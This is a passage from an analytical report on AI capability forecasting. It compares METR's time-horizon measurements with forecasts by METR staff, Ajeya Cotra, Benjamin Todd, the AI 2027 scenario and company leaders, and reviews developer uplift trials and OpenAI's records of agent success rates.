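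Extending the trend to month-long tasks assumes that someone can measure the result. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded. An AI that completed half of the tasks that take people a month would probably complete 80% of those that take around 33 to 42 hours, or about a working week.

### What METR's staff expected

In late 2025, a METR staff member polled colleagues about the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and about half of them were technical researchers. Respondents also gave about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, since it had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

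If their uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, these answers imply a median of about 22 hours. The November result is 0.3 doublings above that.

The growth rate implied by the staff's forecast depends on which results they had already seen. The longest horizon published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Reaching 22 hours by the end of 2026 from that starting point would require a doubling every 4.4 months, which one reader objected was far above trend. But some of the staff may already have seen the result for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, which METR published on 19 December. From there, reaching 22 hours would require a doubling only every six months.

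On the November figure, the horizon has passed 16 hours but not 32, which gives the staff a very good Brier score of 0.09. If METR reports 33 hours before the end of the year, the score becomes 0.30, worse than answering 50% to both questions. The difference between 27 and 33 hours is far smaller than the error bars on a single horizon, so neither score means much, and the implied median is a better guide to how well the staff did.

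### Cotra's forecast and retraction

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. On 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

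She had based the January median on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. That would take the horizon from Opus 4.5's five hours to 20, and she raised the figure to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. In the footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she works out what the published doubling times would have given her. The table compares those figures, her own forecasts and the staff poll with the 27 hours measured in November, and with the 35 hours that the horizon would reach by 31 December if it doubled every 3.6 months.

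| Method | End of 2026 | Error against 27 h | Error against 35 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 trend (212 days) | 16 h | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Two doublings a year | 20 h | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| METR staff, implied median | 22 h | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Cotra's January median | 24 h | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Trend since 2024 (118 days) | 43 h | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Trend in 2025 alone (3.5 months) | 54 h | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Cotra's March guess | over 100 h | −1.9 or worse | −1.5 or worse |

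Claude Opus 4.6 changed her mind. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, because its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. But of the 19 tasks she counted as longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four on all six attempts. Other agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although the specifications were unusually precise. She no longer found it plausible that after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

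Cotra also argued more generally that long tasks may not be hard in the way that METR's tasks are. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a year-long one is nearly always a collection of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project by assigning pieces to the others, and the time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

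### Which of the two holds up better

The January forecast holds up by the terms she set. She predicted the figure METR would report, and she knew that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours. The result is 0.2 doublings above her median, and the 35 hours projected for the end of the year is still within her range. The time horizon would have had to double about every three weeks after 20 November to reach 100 hours by then, and METR takes at least a week or two to measure a model.

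But Cotra's March guess assumed a more accurate growth rate. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours by the end of December takes a doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly what Kinniment and colleagues later reported. Her January median assumed a doubling every 5.3 months, which was too slow, yet that forecast was still close to the result. The 12-hour starting value in her March retraction now looks too high.

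How far the retraction was justified depends on why that starting value looks too high. METR's 12-hour estimate for February is about two and a half times what the November level and pace imply. If TH1.1 overestimated Opus 4.6, she gave too much weight to one noisy measurement. If TH2's tasks are harder than TH1.1 tasks of the same length, the November models might have scored nearly 70 hours on the old scale, and models at the end of the year close to 90. In that case her guess of 100 would be nearly right, and the median of 24 would be almost two doublings too low.

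The evidence at least partly favours the first explanation. Most of METR's checks on Opus 4.6 lowered its estimated horizon to between 7 and 11 hours. Starting from 8 hours, even a 3.6-month doubling time gives only about 64 hours by the end of the year.

Another estimate comes from Todd, who used an internal capability index from Anthropic to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The method relates index scores to METR's measured horizons, so it doesn't need TH2's tasks. The estimate is rough, but much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her March one.

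This doesn't settle her argument about dividing up long projects, because she expected it to matter for tasks of about 80 hours and up, and the best measured horizon is still a third of that. But it counts against her expectation that the effect might already show in 2026. She has not become less worried about fast progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she also called for far more and better evidence.

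### Todd's forecasts

Todd forecast an 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours. The median forecast on the same panel was 3.4 hours. From the panel's baseline of 1.5 hours, Todd's forecast implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which extends the recent trend, while most panelists' forecasts were close to the old trend.

Todd's forecast looks accurate so far. METR's November result implies an 80% horizon of roughly 5.4 to 6.8 hours, within 0.2 doublings of his figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares index-based estimates of the 80% horizon with the length of task that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google, and its ratios imply about 9 and 6 hours. But if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons were as wide as Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon would be only 2.5 hours, and Todd's forecast would be more than a doubling too high.

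He also benefited from the out-of-date baseline that hurt the rest of the panel. If he had started from about 3 hours, the likely true figure at the time, and kept his growth rate, he would have forecast about 12 hours, which looks too high by a factor of two.

His earlier forecasts were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. After joining in August 2025, he predicted that the best scores at the end of 2026 would be 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. By the end of 2025, the best model had scored 40% on FrontierMath and, by his account, the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro had reached 53%. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The only forecast he thinks may prove too high is $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

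In his review, Todd judges that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two were too low. He says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped placing his forecasts halfway between the slow and fast trends, and that they became more accurate afterwards. The time horizon forecast fits that account, but it is only one case and had a favourable baseline.

### Choosing between a long trend and a short one

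A single release can sharply change a doubling time estimated over a short period. On TH1, the best published horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, a doubling every nine months. Five days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was four and a half months.

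The recent trend also looked less steep in mid-2025 than it does now. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, which was a fair reading of the data he had.

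The long trend is far steadier, with a doubling time that has stayed between 196 and 212 days through several versions of the data. But it is steady because it averages over many years, and if the pace changes partway through, the average fits neither period well.

For forecasts of a few months, the choice of trend hardly matters. Doubling times of four and seven months take more than nine months to differ by one doubling, which is about the error in a single measurement. The starting value matters more over that time. Over a year, the results are still ambiguous. Cotra concluded in March that she should have used only the previous year's trend to forecast the next. That would have given her 54 hours, which is no closer to the published result than her actual median. The point halfway between the 2019–2025 trend and the trend since 2024 would have given 27 hours, which is almost exactly right.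 But over the 20 months since March 2025, the two trends differ by more than two doublings, and the trend since 2024 was clearly more accurate.

Two facts supported giving more weight to the faster trend despite its short duration. Developers had begun to train models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, and growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also sped up in 2024. The shift to reinforcement learning also gave some forecasters a reason to expect a slowdown. Because it had used a small share of developers' computing power, they could expand it quickly, but only until it took up a large share. On this view, the seven-month doubling time would return in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not yet show a slowdown.

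Progress could also speed up again. METR studied Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) notes that the speed-up is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. The data on public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

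A one-month horizon would arrive in about April 2027 if the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, and in about June 2028 if the old seven-month trend returned immediately. Even the later date is a year before METR's central estimate, because of the fast growth since March 2025.

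## Forecasts of faster-than-trend progress by scenario writers and company leaders

Some forecasters expected AI to improve faster than even the faster of METR's two trends. The most detailed such forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its programming in early 2027, and its AI systems then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. Company leaders have made much less detailed predictions, often just a sentence and a date.

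### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the modelling behind the story's dates and forecasts when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This AI would do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies at that speed for each of its research engineers.

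The simpler of their two models extends METR's chart in six steps:

1. Start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months, and Lifland's was ten years.
3. Choose a current doubling time. Both used 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.
4. Allow for a change of pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance of steady doublings, and a 10% chance that they would slow down.
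5. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have their models before the public does.
6. Speed up progress as AI begins to help with the research.

A simulation repeats this thousands of times with values drawn from each range, which gives a spread of dates.

Lifland's estimate was ten years on METR's scale, although he thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. He expected such an AI to score far higher than six months because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its baseliners are slower than a company's best engineers. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

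The fourth step matters most. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, then

months for n doublings = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Jurkovic's required horizon of 1.5 months is 9.9 doublings above 15 minutes. Reaching it would take 45 months at a steady doubling rate, until December 2028, or 29 months if the doublings accelerate, until August 2027. Lifland's required horizon of ten years is 16.3 doublings above 15 minutes and would be reached in April 2031 at the steady rate or April 2028 with acceleration. With acceleration, the large difference between the two horizons shifts the date by only eight months.

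For the sixth step, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 5.5 times as fast, and Lifland estimated 8.5 times. The model phased in this speed-up gradually, but they later found a mistake in the code. In their example, the multiplier halfway to a superhuman coder should have been about 1.9, but the program used 3.1. They say this changed the median date by about nine months. The date came out too early because the mistake exaggerated the speed-up.

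Lifland put more weight on their other model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It estimates when AI would match the best humans on those problems, then adds time for what RE-Bench leaves out, such as large codebases and vague instructions. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's medians for these gaps add up to about 43 months, and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to about 75. One of the largest disagreements was over work without automatic feedback, for which Lifland allowed 6 months and FutureSearch 18. FutureSearch noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts.

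### Criticism of the accelerating curve

In the formula above, the total time for n doublings never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Steady growth would complete only ten doublings in that time. The starting point hardly matters. Starting from a horizon of 15 milliseconds, which is 60,000 times shorter than the real one, would delay the model's date for reaching Jurkovic's requirement by only 13 months.

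The best-known criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the blogger titotal. Much of it concerns this curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had already set the probability of acceleration to about zero when trying the simulation.

Lifland replied that the chance of acceleration depends on the horizon, so anyone who starts the model from a much shorter horizon should also lower that chance. In May 2025 he revised the model to make acceleration more likely as horizons grew, and made several other corrections. Together these changes moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because of a better treatment of diminishing returns in research. After seeing the new version, titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

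The argument for some acceleration is better than the argument for this particular curve. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that people handle long projects by planning, remembering and breaking the work into parts. An AI that learned those skills might go from one-month to two-month projects more easily than it went from one day to two. But this doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic also accept that an infinite horizon may be impossible under METR's definition, since success rates could keep falling as tasks get longer.

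By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was relying less on time horizons. In that month's update, it said that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does, and called this a huge weakness. Its preferred method now extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was 2 and would need to reach 20 for full coding automation. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full coding automation in May 2028.

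### The curve against the measurements

The table shows what the simpler model's central inputs give for the 80% horizon, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Date | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 65 min | 71 min | 27 min (Claude Opus 4.5, TH1) |
| November 2026 | 5.4 h | 12 h | about 5.4 to 6.8 h |
| End of 2026 | 7 h | 18 h | — |
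| End of 2027 | 44 h | about 2,000 h | — |
| End of 2028 | 280 h | infinite | — |

The measured value for November 2026 is estimated from METR's 50% horizon, using the usual ratio between the two. By that estimate, the steady version is almost exactly right and the accelerating version is about one doubling too high. This doesn't rule out acceleration, because one doubling is within the error of a single measurement. The two versions don't differ clearly until 2027.

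The curve published with the scenario was much steeper because it had to reach a superhuman coder by March 2027. A post in *tdko's Shortform* put the curve at four hours for the end of 2025, 3.2 doublings above Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. Lifland replied that the curve was a simplified version of the model, but that it was still reasonable to judge the project by it. He and Kokotajlo have since said that the graph contained an error.

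The AI Futures Project prefers to be judged on a central trajectory from the original model, chosen from the simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it calculates that up to the end of 2025 the 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory and 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

The same trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is more than four doublings above METR's November result, and at the current pace the measured horizon would grow by less than half a doubling in the rest of the year. The grading also includes a horizon of about a year for the end of 2026, which confused some readers. That figure comes from a newer model that the project released in December 2025, not from the original scenario.

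The scenario's curve is so steep that an error of four doublings amounts to only a few months. Going from under an hour to 120 hours in a year takes seven or eight doublings, or one about every seven weeks. At that rate, the trajectory would have passed six hours in May or June 2026, or later if it was still accelerating. AI reached that level by November. Progress that took roughly 14 months in the scenario therefore took nearly 20 in reality, about 70% of the predicted pace.

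### The project's own grades

The February 2026 grading covers the scenario's predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%.

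The table compares some of the predictions with what happened. The last row comes from Todd.

| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
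| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, was the clearest case of slow progress. The best score rose 2.5 points in a few months, compared with 13 in the scenario. AI Digest's volunteers also made forecasts for this benchmark that were too high. Revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025 and, on Todd's figures, 0.8 doublings ahead by September 2026.

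Uplift scored badly for a different reason. In early 2025 the project thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably. A METR trial then found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and the project lowered its estimate of where uplift had started. By its revised figures, uplift at the end of 2025 was about where the scenario had assumed it was at the start of the year. The AI Futures Project says uplift rose a lot during the year, so the grade is arguably too harsh, but admits that its uplift estimates are very uncertain.

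Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts and writes that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it predicted. That figure comes from an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The project gives a range because the result depends on which predictions are included and how they are averaged. Its February estimate was 65%, but part of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the list of predictions. Since February, the project had dropped the predictions of computing power for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress was slower than predicted. Dropping old predictions is a sensible way to estimate the current pace, but it makes the 70 to 90% figure a poor measure of the whole scenario's accuracy.

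The figure of roughly 70% derived from time horizons is at the bottom of that range. It depends on a single estimated value, but the project did not choose that value.

The numerical comparisons also omit the scenario's political predictions. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and give them priority in acquiring computing power. The project says this does not seem to have happened, though the scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months the project now measures.

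Outsiders seldom grade scenarios this closely, but *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does so for *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. The scorecard rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

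### A most likely path is not a median

*AI 2027* described the course of events its writers considered most likely, though they thought events would more likely than not take longer. Both can be true because a superhuman coder could hardly arrive much sooner than 2027 but could easily take decades longer, and a distribution with such a long tail peaks well before its median. In Lifland's version of the simpler model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027.

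The next table gives the median dates forecast in April 2025 for a superhuman coder. The last row includes each forecaster's allowance for factors outside the models.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | August 2027 | 2027 | — |
| RE-Bench plus gaps | December 2028 | October 2027 | January 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland, the scenario's main forecaster, gave a median of December 2028, which allows 44 months and would be right if progress averaged 52% of the scenario's pace. His overall judgement of 2030 implies 40% at most. A pace of 70 to 90% is too slow for the scenario but much faster than Lifland expected. His median therefore currently looks too late, though a reader who mistook the scenario for his median would conclude that he had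 predicted too early a date.

That conclusion assumes that progress will continue at the same pace relative to the scenario. Most of the acceleration was still to come, so keeping up with the scenario was much easier in 2025 than it would be in 2027.

The *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others made the same mistake when reporting the project's revisions, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They compared the old most likely date with new medians, which exaggerated the delay. Part of the delay was real, because the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the original in December, had moved its forecasts roughly three to five years later.

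The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. One reason for the change was METR's new task suite. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, still slightly longer than the 3.6 months METR reported in November. The August update changed little, and the project revised its forecasts again in November.

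### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two targets. By September 2026 the company would have an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

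The definition is lenient because it sets no success rate and allows people to help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

METR's results suggest that the claim is still reasonable. A 50% horizon of 27 hours is a little over three working days, so public models can sometimes finish well-defined tasks of that length without help. But if an intern must finish such tasks four times out of five, the models fall short, since their 80% horizon is probably less than one working day.

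OpenAI also reported that its research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. This means that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day, often several at once and sometimes unsuccessfully. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output per human day, but *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that it measures running time, not output. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power.

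As Kahn notes, OpenAI met the goal according to its own metrics. It set and defined the target, collected the data and judged the result itself. A company can also direct staff and computing power towards a target, so OpenAI's target was partly a plan as well as a forecast.

### Other predictions by company leaders

Altman also said in 2025 that he expected time horizons of days in 2026, but he did not give a success rate. His forecast was correct if he meant a 50% success rate, but it was at least twice the measured horizon if he meant 80%. Most of the surveyed experts and METR's seven-month doubling trend were too low over the same period, so he did well for a company leader.

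Claims that a model can do days of work may also refer to how long it runs. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could work continuously on software for 30 hours. METR measured the model's 50% horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. Both figures can be correct because the horizon doesn't measure running time.

Predictions from Anthropic's leaders have been harder to defend. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. AI was not writing 90% of code across the software industry as a whole in September 2025, when the six months ended.

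AI had not taken over most of the work even at Anthropic by September 2025, whatever its share of the lines of code. The AI Futures Project cites internal surveys in which heavy users of the company's coding tool reported a median speed-up of 1.25 that month, which means AI saved them a fifth of their time. In a survey the following April, the average speed-up was 4, a saving of three quarters. These are employees' own estimates and are probably too high. If the prediction was about work and not lines of code, even Anthropic, the company best placed to fulfil it, was still short of 90% after 13 months.

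Anthropic's broader prediction is the most ambitious. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance.

The prediction's deadline hasn't quite passed. The prediction looks best in mathematics, where AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But the models METR tested in November could not design a useful evaluation of an AI system, which is ordinary work for AI researchers. Unless something changes very quickly, the prediction will be wrong, though not absurdly so.

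Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Were company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

Todd concludes that AI company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". His rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He chose and judged their statements himself, and he was arguing that almost everyone else had underestimated AI.

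The statements above roughly fit his rule. By OpenAI's own judgement, the research intern arrived on time. Horizons of days did too, if a 50% success rate is enough. Amodei's coding prediction had only partly come true after more than twice the time he gave. But a handful of statements can't establish a general pattern, especially since people tend to remember the boldest ones.

The rule allows a larger error than "only a little" suggests. A development that was expected in six months but takes 18 is late by 3.3 doublings at the current pace. By comparison, the LEAP experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 will be 1.0 to 1.4 doublings too low if that pace lasts until then. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, the rule also barely constrains longer predictions. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" about two years ahead, so a factor of three would allow it to arrive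 as late as 2031.

Company leaders' forecasts should be most accurate about six months ahead, because leaders have already seen the next generation of models. Longer-range forecasts depend on research that nobody has done yet, and two of them can soon be checked. Anthropic's forecast runs to early 2027. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, said when he left the company in February 2026 that AI would begin to improve itself in a continuing loop within 12 months.

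## Trials and records of real work

Scenario writers and company leaders mostly made predictions about work, and benchmarks are a poor test of those predictions. Experiments on people doing their own jobs are better, as are AI companies' records of what their agents do. Many forecasts that look too low compared with METR's chart look too high compared with this evidence. The first clear case was in 2025, when economists and machine-learning researchers expected AI to make experienced programmers much faster, but METR found that it had slowed them down.

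### The 2025 developer trial

METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on those projects anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, most developers used the AI code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were divided at random, any consistent difference in working time should come from the tools.

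The developers forecast the effect beforehand and estimated it again afterwards. METR also asked outside experts for forecasts.

| | Change in working time with AI | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | −1.0 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | −0.9 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | −0.6 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | −0.6 |
| Measured | +19% | |

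The economists overestimated developers' working speed with AI by about one doubling. They expected 1/0.61 = 1.64 times normal speed, but the measured speed was 1/1.19 = 0.84 times normal, and log₂(0.84/1.64) is −1.0. This error is about as large as the LEAP experts' probable error on the 80% horizon, but in the other direction. The confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), and even at 2% the economists would have been 0.7 doublings too high.

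The developers' second estimate is more worrying than their first because they had just done the work and still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Anthropic's staff surveys and every other self-reported speed-up could be wrong in the same way.

One trial with 16 people is also weak evidence of what the next trial would find. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, repeated trials could find that AI changes working time by anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase, and the chance that AI slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. The range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is a good reason not to assume that other trials would also find a 19% slowdown.

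The slowdown seemed to contradict METR's own chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who worked on the trial, discussed this in a talk for AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. The horizon measures what an agent completes alone, while the trial measured the effect of letting people use AI in work they already do. The two also measure task length differently. The developers in the trial were maintainers, who know their project's code well, and in Kwa and colleagues' small experiment outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. By that ratio, a job that took one of these developers two hours would be 10 to 36 hours long on METR's scale, far beyond any model's horizon in early 2025, so it would have been surprising if the tools had helped much.

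### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Taken at face value, the estimate for returning developers was now close to the 24% time saving that the original group had forecast for the tools of early 2025. But both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in two hours but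 would otherwise take 20.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back even a few tasks on which the saving would be large. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI cuts that time by 4%. The developer holds back a tenth task that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but across all ten tasks AI would have cut the total from 38 hours to about 19.

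METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up, and calls them only very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says recent models appear to speed developers up materially.

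The 19% slowdown was measured with the models and editors of February to June 2025. Since then, the longest 50% horizon has grown from about one hour to 27 hours, and developers have moved from editors that suggest code to agents that write it while the developers do other things.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again depend on self-reports. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers put the increase in the value of their work from AI at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the increase was that large. The estimate also depends on what people count. METR distinguishes a speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, a speed-up on the tasks they do now, and an increase in the value of what they produce. Someone who now makes ten charts a day because AI has made them quick to make may be ten times faster at that work while producing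 only slightly more value.

### A pilot in which everyone has AI

Another way to avoid the problem is to let every participant use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares a later model with an earlier one, so the gain over having no AI could be much larger. The design also prevented participants from choosing easier or more suitable tasks. But it was a pilot with a single task. Optimizing a running time is also close to the best case for AI, because a program can score every attempt and Opus 4.6 was already unusually strong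 on optimization problems in METR's suite.

The pilot is evidence against the idea that newer models are better only on benchmarks. It can't show how much faster a whole research project would go, because most projects include work that can't be measured by running time.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of agents at work. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

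In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI agent examines sessions in which researchers used a coding agent, looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and labels it a success or a failure. The task's length is an estimate of how long a human would have taken, and nobody timed a person on these tasks. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of the trend omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It revised the method for the November figures.

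Every step introduces errors that METR's procedure avoids. The classifier can mistake a plausible result for a correct one, and abandoned or ambiguous work may be more likely to end up among the uncertain cases, which would make the agents look better than they are. Even METR's experts, who specialise in the work, often misjudged a task's length by a factor of two or more.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

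| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories and may include some of the narrower tasks in the other rows.

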